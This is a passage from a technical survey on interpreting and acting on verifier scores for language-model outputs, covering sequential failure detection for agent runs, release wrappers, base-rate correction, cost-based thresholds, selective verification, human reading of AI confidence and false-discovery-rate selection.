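Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to the scores of any verifier that rates an agent's run after each step. Their null hypothesis is that the run will end in a right output, so strong evidence against it is a reason to flag the run. The evidence is a density ratio:

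M_t = p(scores up to step t | failure) / p(scores up to step t | success).

The product of the factors 4 and 2/3 above is such a ratio. If the designer knew both densities, M_t would be an e-process, and in failing runs its logarithm would grow at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process.

Nobody knows the densities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. For each step t they fit a logistic regression that predicts from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If g_t is the predicted probability and s is the share of all runs that succeed, Bayes' rule gives

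M_t ≈ (1 − g_t)/g_t × s/(1 − s).

If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives this one a 0.2 probability of success, such a score is about six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones (0.8/0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 6).

An estimated ratio may grow on average even in successful runs, in which case Ville's inequality no longer justifies a threshold of 1/α. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold from data:

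1. The designer splits the labelled runs in two and fits the classifiers on one half.
2. For each successful run in the other half, the designer records the highest value that M_t reaches at any step.
3. The designer sorts these n maxima and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which a binomial variable with n trials and success probability 1 − α is at least k with probability at most δ.

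A run's score crosses a threshold at some step if and only if its maximum score does, so checks at every step reduce to one check of the maximum. If the runs are independent draws from the same population, then with confidence 1 − δ the threshold flags at most a fraction α of successful runs.

No suitable k exists when (1 − α)^n is greater than δ, and E-valuator then never flags anything. With both α and δ at 5%, the designer needs

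n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4,

or 59 successful runs. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest of all the maxima, so a single strange run can determine it. The second-highest becomes available only at 93. These counts include only successful runs in one half of the data, so an agent that succeeds 57% of the time would need about 210 labelled runs in total. Moreover, 5% and 5% together guarantee an overall false alarm rate of only 10%. To keep the overall rate at 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which requires 116 successful runs.

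### How well E-valuator works

Sadhuka and colleagues tested three agents on six datasets. Aviary, which calls tools such as search, answered questions from GSM8k (school mathematics) and HotpotQA (general questions). OctoTools, another tool-calling agent, answered medical questions from MedQA. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned step by step through problems from MATH and AIME (competition mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions). Claude Haiku 3.5 output a probability of success after each call by the tool-calling agents, and the process reward model Math-Shepherd scored each of Sonnet's steps. These verifiers were fairly weak, with AUCs from 0.592 to 0.700.

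In the main experiments 20% of the runs served for calibration and 80% for testing, over 50 random splits. E-valuator kept the false alarm rate within the limit on every dataset. These are the results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, where power is the share of failing runs that a method flags:

| Method | False alarm rate | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw probability of success below 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
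| Estimated ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| E-valuator | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Raw score with the binomial threshold | 0.12 | 0.36 |

A 40% limit is much looser than most users would accept, but it shows the differences clearly. The method in the last row sets its threshold the same way as E-valuator, but without the density ratio. Its false alarm rate is far below the limit, perhaps because Haiku tends to output round numbers and many runs therefore tie at the threshold. Some of E-valuator's advantage may therefore come from breaking ties.

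A fourth baseline recalibrated the raw scores with isotonic regression before applying the same cut-off, and also exceeded its limits. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example of how this can happen even with perfect calibration. Suppose 99,000 of 100,000 runs have a 0.5% probability of success and the other 1,000 have a 50% probability. A user who flags every run with a probability below 1% flags 495 of the 995 successful runs, a false alarm rate of about 50%.

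Stopping flagged runs early saved tokens, but not always many. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. The raw, recalibrated and binomial-threshold verifiers needed more than 98% of the tokens to reach similar accuracy. Skipping a random 14% of the problems would do almost as well as E-valuator, keeping 86% of the accuracy with 86% of the tokens. The benefit was clearer in the best result that Sadhuka and colleagues report, which kept 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one dataset.

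An independent comparison, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to E-valuator. It tested E-valuator against a single threshold on the raw score, also set from calibration runs. On MATH problems, with a newer process reward model as the verifier, the single threshold had similar power and flagged failing solutions about halfway through on average, earlier than E-valuator did. This average covers only the failures that each method caught, so a method that also catches some difficult cases late will look slower. On harmful content, each method had more power on one of the two datasets. A designer with a good verifier should probably try the single threshold first, since it needs no classifiers.

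Schirmer and colleagues also confirmed that the estimated ratio needs its own threshold. For solutions by Mistral-7B, a threshold of 1/α produced more false alarms than allowed at limits of both 5% and 10%, while the binomial threshold stayed within both limits. The verifier mattered more than the method. At a limit of 30%, power was above 0.9 with the process reward model but only about 0.5 with the generator's own token probabilities.

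A user who mainly fears missed failures needs a limit on the miss rate. Schirmer and colleagues set the single threshold to provide one, but this produces more false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues note that E-valuator could also limit the miss rate if its two hypotheses were swapped. It would then clear runs that look successful, so it would flag a failing run only at the end, when no run time is left to save.

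### A wrapper that decides when to release an output

Cho and Sun study a system that generates a candidate, scores it and revises it until something stops it. They wrap the system in a program, called a release wrapper, that releases the current candidate once the evidence is strong enough, or abstains after a fixed number of steps. The null hypothesis is that the system can't solve the task at all. A wrong candidate on a solvable task doesn't make this hypothesis true, because a later revision may be right.

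Before deployment, the designer runs the system on other tasks, identifies wrong candidates with a stronger check, and keeps the highest verifier scores among them as a pool. At each step t, the wrapper ranks the new candidate's score against the pool and computes a p-value p_t, using the same formula as for a p-score but comparing only with these hard cases. A score of 0.97 is weak evidence that a candidate is correct if wrong candidates often reach it.

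The wrapper then converts each p-value into a factor and multiplies the factors together:

E_t = f(p_1) × f(p_2) × … × f(p_t).

The function f must not increase with p, and its average over p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 must be at most 1. Cho and Sun use a multiple of p^(−η), capped for very small p. In their main experiment η is 0.7, and the reported values correspond to a factor of about 0.405 × p^(−0.7). A p-value below roughly 0.275 therefore raises the evidence and a higher one lowers it. The wrapper releases the candidate when E_t reaches 1/α, which is 10 for a limit of 10%.

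### Results on programming tasks

Cho and Sun tested the wrapper on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote ten programs in sequence for each task. The verifier's score was the share of 30 visible tests that a program passed, and a program counted as correct if it passed 70 hidden tests. On 148 of the 178 held-out tasks, at least one of the ten programs was correct. The other 30 tasks counted as unsolvable for this system.

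The pool contained 170 scores of wrong programs, 24 of them perfect. Even a program that passed all 30 visible tests therefore got a p-value of 25/171 = 0.146. The counts below follow from the rates that Cho and Sun report:

| Release rule | Released on 30 unsolved tasks | Released on 148 solved tasks | Wrong programs among all released | Average step on solved tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
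| Wrapper, α = 0.20 | 1 | 119 | 1 of 120 | 4.3 |
| Wrapper, α = 0.10 | 0 | 114 | 0 of 114 | 6.3 |
| Wrapper, α = 0.05 | 0 | 110 | 1 of 110 | 7.2 |
| First p-value ≤ 0.20 | 2 | 147 | 6 of 149 | 1.4 |
| First p-value ≤ 0.10 | 0 | 0 | none released | – |
| Low token entropy | 23 | 116 | 37 of 139 | 2.0 |
| High, stable score | 7 | 138 | 11 of 145 | 2.5 |

No single p-value here can be as low as 0.10, but repeated p-values of 0.146 can push the evidence past 10, because each multiplies it by 1.56. The wrapper is clearly safer than the rules based on entropy or stability, but its comparison with "first p-value ≤ 0.20" is closer. That rule releases the first program that passes all 30 visible tests, because passing 29 gives a p-value of 0.216. It released 143 right programs and 6 wrong ones. The wrapper at α = 0.10 avoided those 6 errors but released 29 fewer right programs and needed about five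 more attempts per task. Zero false releases on 30 unsolved tasks is also weak evidence, since the exact 95% interval for the false release rate extends to 11.6%.

### When the pool of failures is not hard enough

The wrapper's limit depends on one assumption, that the pool is conservative. On tasks that the system can't solve, the new score at every step must be no more likely to exceed any given level than a score drawn at random from the pool, whatever happened at earlier steps.

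Task Mbpp/74, which asks whether a list of words follows a given pattern, breaks this assumption. All ten programs were wrong, and all ten passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. Each got a p-value of 0.216, which multiplied the evidence by 1.185, so the evidence reached 5.5 at step ten. Cho and Sun present this as a case of safe abstention at α = 0.10. But at that rate the evidence would have passed the threshold of 10 at step 14, so only the ten-step limit prevented a release. At α = 0.20, where the threshold is 5, the wrapper released the tenth program, which is the one false release in the first row of the table.

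A generator that makes the same mistake ten times gets the same high score ten times, and the wrapper counts each score as new evidence. Once a wrong program has scored 29 out of 30, the next one is very likely to do so too, whereas only about a fifth of the pool scores are that high. A wrong program that passed all 30 visible tests every time would reach 10 at the sixth step. A harder pool reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because repeated perfect scores on unsolvable tasks would break the assumption unless every score in the pool were also perfect, in which case the wrapper would never release anything.

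Cho and Sun chose their pool, the top 55% of wrong scores, by checking it on separate tasks. With all wrong scores in the pool, 42% of the steps on unsolved tasks had p-values of 0.20 or less, more than twice the permitted share. The figure fell to 11% when the pool held only the top 55%. This check covered 88 steps from ten tasks and combined all the steps, so it couldn't show whether one high score makes the next more likely. A more relevant check would run the full wrapper on many unsolved tasks and count how often the evidence ever crosses the threshold.

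They also prove a bound for small violations. If the distribution of p-values at each step differs from the assumed one by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the limit after T steps becomes α(1 + Mε)^T, where M is the largest possible factor. The largest factor in this experiment is 1.56, so with M = 1.56 and ε = 0.05, a 10% limit rises to 21% after ten steps. Repeating one score every time is a much larger violation, for which this bound is useless.

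### What each limit covers

E-valuator limits how many good runs a user stops, while the release wrapper limits how often a system releases something on tasks it can't solve. Neither limits the share of released outputs that are wrong, and the mix of tasks matters for both methods.

With E-valuator's HotpotQA rates, a false alarm rate of 0.31 and a power of 0.78, 28% of flagged runs would have succeeded if half of all runs succeed. If 90% of runs succeed, the figure is 78%. For the wrapper, let u be the share of unsolvable tasks, β the release rate on solvable tasks, and q the share of releases on solvable tasks that are wrong. Cho and Sun show that the share of all released outputs that are wrong is at most

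q + (1 − q) × uα / (uα + (1 − u)β).

With α = 0.10, β = 0.77 and q = 0, this is 2.6% in the experiment, where 17% of tasks were unsolved. It would be 54% if 90% of tasks were unsolvable. The wrapper also doesn't limit q, so a user could see many wrong outputs on solvable tasks without the guarantee being violated.

Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, control errors among accepted outputs more directly, by limiting the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong. They test each proposal separately, with "this proposal is wrong" as the null hypothesis. To get a valid e-value from an estimated density ratio, they compare the new proposal's ratio with those of wrong proposals from past runs, much as an e-score does. The method needs labelled past runs that are independent of one another, but the proposals within a run can depend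 on each other in any way.

This limit still differs from the selective error, because a run with no accepted proposal counts as error-free. If the system accepts a proposal in only 10% of runs and half of those proposals are wrong, the expected share of errors is 5%, while the selective error is 50%. The method also has to divide its error tolerance, α, among the proposals. With α = 0.10 split equally over ten rounds, the first acceptance requires an e-value of 100. Hegazy and colleagues use labelled runs to find a less strict schedule.

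### Reporting the evidence without stopping

A verifier can report the running evidence after each step and let the user decide whether to stop. E-valuator's ratio works as a rejection score, since higher values give more reason to expect failure. But because the ratio is an estimate, a value of 20 doesn't come with the 5% guarantee it would have in an exact e-process.

A designer can instead rank the run's highest ratio so far against the maxima of successful calibration runs. If 2 of 99 calibration maxima are at least as high, the running p-value is (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The p-value never rises as the run continues. If the runs are exchangeable, a successful run has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 0.05 or less. A low p-value is evidence of failure, the opposite of what a low p-score means.

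With an exact e-process against the null that the output is wrong, users can also wait until they stop to choose their tolerance. The reciprocal of the evidence at that step is an e-score. They have to use the current evidence rather than an earlier peak, because the reciprocal of the peak is only a p-value, which requires a tolerance fixed beforehand.

The evidence in Cho and Sun's wrapper applies to the task as a whole, not to the current program. On task Mbpp/643, which asks whether a word contains a "z" away from its ends, the system alternated between right and wrong programs. The evidence was 4.0 at step five, when the program was right, and 8.9 at step eight, when it was wrong. At α = 0.10 the wrapper released a right program at step nine, but at α = 0.125, with a threshold of 8, it would have released the wrong one at step eight. An interface that shows this evidence should therefore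 label it as evidence that the system can solve the task, and score the current program separately.

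## Reading one score and choosing an action

A user who sees a score of 0.05 first has to know which kind of score it is, because each kind invites a different mistake:

| Score | What 0.05 means | False inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of error | In the population behind the calibration set, 5% of outputs with this score are wrong | 5% of my own outputs with this score are wrong, whatever I ask |
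| p-score | A wrong output gets a score this low at most 5% of the time | This output has a 95% chance of being right |
| e-score | The e-value is 20, and the e-values of wrong outputs average at most 1 | I settled on 0.05 after seeing the score, so my risk of error is at most 5% |

In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the p-score ranks each answer against wrong ones only. About 10 of the wrong answers get a p-score of 0.05 or less. If 390 right answers also score that low, 2.5% of the answers in this range are wrong. If the verifier is poor and only 10 right answers score that low, half of the answers in this range are wrong.

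An e-score's guarantee averages over all prompts, so it doesn't cap the risk on the subset of prompts where the user chose a tolerance of 0.05. A user can calculate expected loss directly only from a probability of error, and only if that probability is calibrated for the user's own mix of outputs.

### One flag at three base error rates

To update the odds of an error after a verifier flags an answer, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the flag's likelihood ratio. In the example, the verifier flags 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.70/0.05 = 14. When 20% of answers are wrong, the odds of an error before a flag are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A flag raises them to 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, which is a probability of 3.5/4.5, or 78%.

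When only 2% of answers are wrong, the same calculation gives odds of 0.02/0.98 × 14 = 0.29, or a 22% probability that a flagged answer is wrong. Among 1,000 answers, the verifier flags 14 of the 20 wrong ones and 49 of the 980 right ones, so 49 of its 63 flags are false alarms.

| Base error rate | Flagged answers that are wrong | Passed answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 93% | 24% |
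| 20% | 78% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 22% | 0.6% |

The verifier distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones equally well in all three rows. Even so, if a team tests it on hard problems and deploys it on easy ones, most of the answers it flags will be correct.

### Correcting a probability for a new base error rate

The same reasoning corrects any calibrated probability. Let b be the base error rate in the calibration data, b′ the rate in use, and p the probability of error for some score. In the calibration data, Bayes' rule gives

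p/(1 − p) = (likelihood ratio of the score) × b/(1 − b).

If the likelihood ratio stays the same, the corrected probability p′ satisfies the same equation with b′ in place of b. Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula. It adjusts a score of 0.05 from a calibration set where 20% of outputs are wrong to 0.004 where 2% are wrong and to 0.17 where 50% are.

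The correction assumes that the proportions of right and wrong outputs may differ between the calibration set and deployment, but that the distribution of scores within each group stays the same. This holds if a designer balanced the calibration set by dropping right answers at random. It is less plausible if the error rate rose because users started asking harder questions.

Results from Kiyani and colleagues show both situations. They had the model DeepSeek-Chat rate its confidence in GPT-4o-mini's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset:

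| Difficulty | Wrong solutions | Mean confidence, right solutions | Mean confidence, wrong solutions | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 2 | 7.8% | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Level 3 | 17.3% | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Level 5 | 52.1% | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Between levels 2 and 3 the error rate more than doubled, but the mean scores barely changed, so the correction is probably a fair approximation. At level 5 the verifier was much less confident in correct solutions. A correction from level 2 would probably overstate the risk of solutions with middling scores, because more of them are correct than the formula predicts. A designer who expects the scores to shift like this needs new labels.

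A user who doesn't know the new base error rate can estimate it without labels, under the same assumption. In the running example, the verifier should flag a share 0.70b′ + 0.05(1 − b′) of all answers. If it flags 6.3%, b′ is 0.02. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) proposes a method that uses the scores themselves. The user starts with the calibration rate, corrects every new score, uses the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

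They trained a neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes and applied it to data where one class made up 10%. The iterative method estimated that class's share at 14.7%, and counting the network's decisions, as in the flag example, gave 18.1%. Correcting the network's outputs with the iterative estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that the true rate would have given. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) adds that overconfident classifiers need calibrating first.

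### A threshold for each user

Let c_r be the cost of rejecting a right output and c_m the cost of passing a wrong one. If an output has probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs p × c_m on average and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × c_r. Rejecting is cheaper when

p > c_r/(c_r + c_m).

Both costs are differences between the cost of accepting an answer and the cost of rejecting it. Suppose a publisher sends every rejected answer to an editor, who costs 1 per answer whether it is right or wrong, and a printed mistake costs 10. Rejecting a right answer wastes 1. Printing a wrong one costs 10 but saves the editor's fee, so c_m is 9 and the threshold is 0.1. Elkan warns that people can easily measure entries in a cost table from different baselines.

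For a practice app, showing a wrong answer and withholding a right one might be equally bad, which puts the threshold at 0.5. The app and the publisher can share a single calibrated score. Suppose it takes four values on the 1,000 answers:

| Score | Answers | Wrong | App, threshold 0.5 | Publisher, threshold 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 500 | 10 | Accept | Accept |
| 0.20 | 250 | 50 | Accept | Reject |
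| 0.40 | 150 | 60 | Accept | Reject |
| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | Reject | Reject |

The app shows 120 wrong answers and withholds 20 right ones, for a loss of 140. The publisher prints 10 wrong answers and sends 310 right ones to the editor, for a loss of 10 × 9 + 310 = 400. If they swapped thresholds, the app's loss would rise to 320 and the publisher's to 1,100.

The threshold can also vary from output to output. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. So the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 0.15, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 0.04. Similarly, software that runs an agent's commands could require a much lower probability of error before deleting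 a file than before listing a folder.

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a user with one threshold needs the score to be accurate only near that threshold. If answers with a true error rate of 0.02 got a score of 0.20, the app would act as before, but the publisher would reject 500 good prospects. Uncertainty about the base error rate widens the range of scores that must be accurate. If the publisher's base rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the correction puts its threshold between 0.06 and 0.20 on a score calibrated at a base rate of 20%. A designer who doesn't know who will use the score has to make it accurate across its whole range.

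### When to pay for a better check

A third option for the publisher is a perfect check that costs 0.3 per answer. Accepting still costs 9p on average, and rejecting costs 1 − p. Accepting is cheapest when 9p < 0.3, so when p is below 0.033. Rejecting is cheapest when 1 − p < 0.3, so when p is above 0.7. The publisher should check answers with p between these two values.

In the table above, the publisher accepts the 500 answers scored 0.02, checks the 400 scored 0.20 or 0.40, and rejects the 100 scored 0.80. The total cost is 90 + 120 + 20 = 230, compared with 400 without any checks and 300 for checking every answer. A check that cost more than 0.9 would never be worthwhile, because the better of accepting and rejecting has an expected cost of at most 0.9, which occurs at a score of 0.1.

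A less reliable check is worth using over a narrower range of p. If it missed 20% of wrong answers, checking would cost 0.3 + 0.2 × 9p on average, and the range would shrink to between 0.042 and 0.25. The upper end moves most because, when an answer is probably wrong, missed errors add more to the average cost of checking, while rejecting the answer outright has a low average cost.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that two thresholds are always enough when the score is a calibrated probability and the check is perfect. If W is the probability that an output is right, a check costs 1, accepting a wrong output costs a and rejecting a right one costs b, the best possible average cost is

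E[min{1, a(1 − W), bW}].

The three terms are the costs of checking, accepting and rejecting. Calibration lets the user compare them. Sharpness determines how often accepting or rejecting costs less than checking. With the constant score of 0.20 from earlier, the publisher would check every answer, at a cost of 300. The score in the table reduces that cost by 70 because it identifies some answers that are very likely to be good and some that are very likely to be bad.

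### Learning the thresholds during use

Many verifiers are not calibrated, and the outputs may change over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that adjusts both thresholds as it goes. It uses a confidence score w, so high values lead to acceptance. The user sets a target α for the miss rate and β for the false alarm rate. For each output:

1. The algorithm accepts the output if w is above the upper threshold, rejects it if w is below the lower one, and otherwise sends it to the expensive check.
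2. With a small probability q, it also checks an output that it would have accepted or rejected.
3. If a check finds a wrong output, the upper threshold changes by η × (1 − α)/q if w was above it and by −η × α/q if not, where η is a step size. For outputs between the thresholds, q is 1.
4. If a check finds a right output, the lower threshold changes in the corresponding way to keep false alarms near β.

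With α = 0.05, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, finding one wrong output among those due for acceptance raises the upper threshold by 0.095, while finding one between the thresholds lowers it by 0.0005. Dividing by q makes up for the outputs that the algorithm didn't check, so the threshold stops drifting when 5% of wrong outputs score above it. Without the random checks, the algorithm could accept nearly everything and never detect its mistakes.

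Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay within their targets plus a margin, for any outputs and however bad the score. With the values above and 95% confidence, the margin falls slowly, from about 0.43 after 1,000 wrong outputs to 0.03 after 100,000. In the experiments, the error rates came much closer to the targets than the proof guarantees. On MATH, with both targets at 5%, they ended between 4.3% and 5.3%. But the step sizes and starting thresholds differed from task to task, and a new user wouldn't know which values to pick.

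The clearest savings were on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, which GPT-4o-mini filled in one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat scored each digit, and the expensive check was a program that knew the solution:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
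| Both targets at 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Never check | 33.6% | 0 |

A useful baseline is a coin toss that decides whether to check every digit of a puzzle or none. At an average of 2.87 checks per puzzle, the coin toss would solve about 39% of puzzles, roughly four percentage points less than the algorithm solved using the scores. At the loosest target, the algorithm did no better than the coin toss.

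On the hardest MATH problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks when it checked everything. DeepSeek-Chat's scores were less decisive on these problems, with an average distance from 0.5 of 0.36, compared with 0.47 on easy ones. For each check, GPT-4o compared the final answer with the known solution, which real users don't have.

The algorithm looks only at the score, so its targets apply to all outputs together and not to each subject separately.

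### Checking candidates until one passes

The publisher's thresholds depend only on costs, because each answer stands alone. The calculation changes when a user needs just one output that has passed an expensive check and can ask the generator for more candidates. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study this case. Generating and scoring a candidate costs c_g, a check costs c_v, and h(R) is the probability that a candidate with score R passes. They prove that the user should check a candidate exactly when h(R) exceeds a break-even value τ, which solves

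c_v × E[max{h(R) − τ, 0}] = τ × c_g.

The expected total cost is then c_v/τ.

Suppose a candidate costs 1 and a check costs 10. On an easy problem, 20% of candidates have a high score and a 50% chance of passing, and the rest have a 5% chance. The equation becomes 2 × (0.5 − τ) = τ, so the threshold τ is 0.33 and the expected cost is 30. On a hard problem, the high-scoring candidates have only a 10% chance and the rest 1%, so τ is 0.067 and the expected cost is 150. A candidate with a 10% chance of passing is therefore worth checking on the hard problem but not on the easy one, where the user can expect a better candidate soon.

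Nobody knows h in advance for a new problem. Dughmi and colleagues propose ADAP, which works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates more candidates, then checks the highest-scoring of all those not yet checked. The scores don't need to be calibrated, but a higher score must never mean a lower chance of passing on the same problem. They prove that ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times the best possible. That factor is too large to be reassuring in practice, so the experiments matter more.

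The experiments used problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest for schools, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With the costs above, ADAP found a correct solution at an average cost of 1,819 on HMMT and 748 on LiveCodeBench, about three and four times the cost of the best plan chosen with hindsight. At the same average cost, a fixed plan with the same number of candidates and checks for every problem succeeded in only 74.4% of trials on HMMT and 88.0% on LiveCodeBench.

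These figures exclude the problems for which the generator produced no correct solution, 33 of the 60 on HMMT. ADAP would keep running on such problems, so a user has to set a limit. ADAP also averaged 155 checks per HMMT problem, which is feasible for a program that compares answers but not for a human expert.

### How people read a confidence number

Cost thresholds assume that the user reads a score of 0.1 as a 10% chance. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested how people use an AI's confidence when they have no other information. In each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, and its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could use only the confidence to judge the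 claim. The AI was right in half of the trials.

| Condition | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high confidence when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to allow for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants initially treated a stated confidence of 50% as about a 65% chance of being right. When the scale was reversed, 44% of participants never got far above chance, compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

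The early trials are probably the better guide to real use, since few users find out immediately whether each output was right. The experiment also tested participants' ability to find a cut-off more than their ability to read probabilities. Even in the standard condition, the AI was right more than 99% of the time when it showed 70% confidence, so participants only had to learn the confidence level above which the AI was likely to be right.

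The reversed condition is a warning for anyone who displays a rejection score, because people expect a high number to be good. The label "Chance that this answer is wrong: 5%" is much less likely to be misread than "score: 0.05".

An AI's confidence score often has less influence on people who have their own opinion. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer lowered the odds that they would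 adopt a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

High AI certainty also makes people slightly surer of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was certain and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it wasn't. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that low AI confidence made users of a breast-cancer system trust the AI less and take longer over a diagnosis, and that their performance fell slightly.

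A designer could respond by adjusting the score that people see. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusted calibrated scores using prospect theory, which describes how people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and found that people made better decisions. But an adjusted score is no longer a probability of error, so a program that applies a cost threshold to it will choose wrongly. The adjusted score should therefore be shown only to people, and the original probability should stay available.

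### What to report with the score

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) collects advice for designers, including that a bare confidence value doesn't necessarily help people understand a result, and that a suggested action is often better. A suggested action requires known costs, which the verifier's designer usually doesn't have. The designer can at least supply what users need to work out the action themselves. For an answer in the bin from the earlier calibration example, where 15 of 100 answers were wrong, the report might read:

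| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Event and direction | Chance that the final answer is wrong: 0.15 |
| Population | School algebra and geometry problems, one answer to each; 20% of answers wrong |
| Date | Labels from September 2026, with the versions of the generator and verifier |
| Calibration size | 1,000 answers, of which 100 had similar scores |
| Interval | 0.09 to 0.24, with 95% confidence |

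A teacher can see from the stated event that the score doesn't cover the working. The base error rate should be listed with the population because nobody can correct the probability without that rate. The date and versions let a user check whether the generator has changed since. For a p-score or an e-score, the first row should give the score's name, its null hypothesis, and whether the calibration counted prompts without a wrong response.

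The interval shows whether more labels could change the decision. The practice app's threshold of 0.5 is far above the interval's upper end of 0.24, so the app can show the answer. The publisher's threshold of 0.1 lies inside the interval. The publisher should still reject the answer, because the best estimate of 0.15 is above that threshold, but if many answers fall in this bin, labelling a few hundred more could save a lot of editing.

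## Using scores to select among many outputs or to cut parts of one

A user who receives a thousand scored answers may care more about how many wrong answers they accept than about any single answer. A user with one long answer may want to keep only its sound parts. Scores can help with both, but the two uses have different kinds of guarantees.

### Accepting part of a batch

The false discovery rate, or FDR, is the expected share of wrong outputs among those that a user accepts from a batch:

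FDR = E[ wrong outputs accepted / max(outputs accepted, 1) ].

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong counts as 0 when the user accepts nothing. If a user accepts three outputs from a batch, the share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so an FDR of 5% describes an average over many batches. For example, 15 of 100 such batches might each have one wrong output among the three accepted, and the rest none.

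The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses p-scores to keep the FDR at or below a limit α. The user sorts the m p-scores in a batch from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest is at most αk/m, and accepts the k outputs with the lowest p-scores. For five outputs and a limit of 5%:

| k | p-score | Limit, 0.05 × k/5 | Within the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
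| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | No |

The largest k that passes is 3, so the user accepts the first three outputs.

The limits come from estimating the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Suppose the p-scores count all calibration prompts, including those without a wrong response. Then the probability that an output is both wrong and has a p-score of t or less is at most t, so a user who accepts every output up to t, out of m in total, should expect at most m × t wrong ones. If the user accepts k outputs, the estimated share of wrong ones is at most mt/k. This is 5 × 0.03/3 = 5% for the first three outputs and 5 × 0.20/4 = 25% for the first four.

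Because this procedure accounts for how many outputs pass, it limits the expected share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which a fixed p-score cut-off does not. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, 10 wrong ones passed the cut-off, along with 390 right ones for a good verifier or 10 for a poor one. A p-score that counts all prompts would be about 0.01 at that cut-off, so the estimated share of wrong answers is 1,000 × 0.01/400 = 2.5% for the good verifier and 1,000 × 0.01/20 = 50% for the poor one. At a limit of 5%, the procedure would accept the good verifier's 400 answers but not the poor one's 20.

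Whether the user accepts an output can depend on the rest of the batch. If the three lowest p-scores were 0.025, 0.028 and 0.030, only the third would be within its own limit, but the user would accept all three. If the third rose to 0.035, the user would accept none. So although a verifier can report a p-score for each output separately, only someone with the whole batch can run the selection.

### Conformal Alignment

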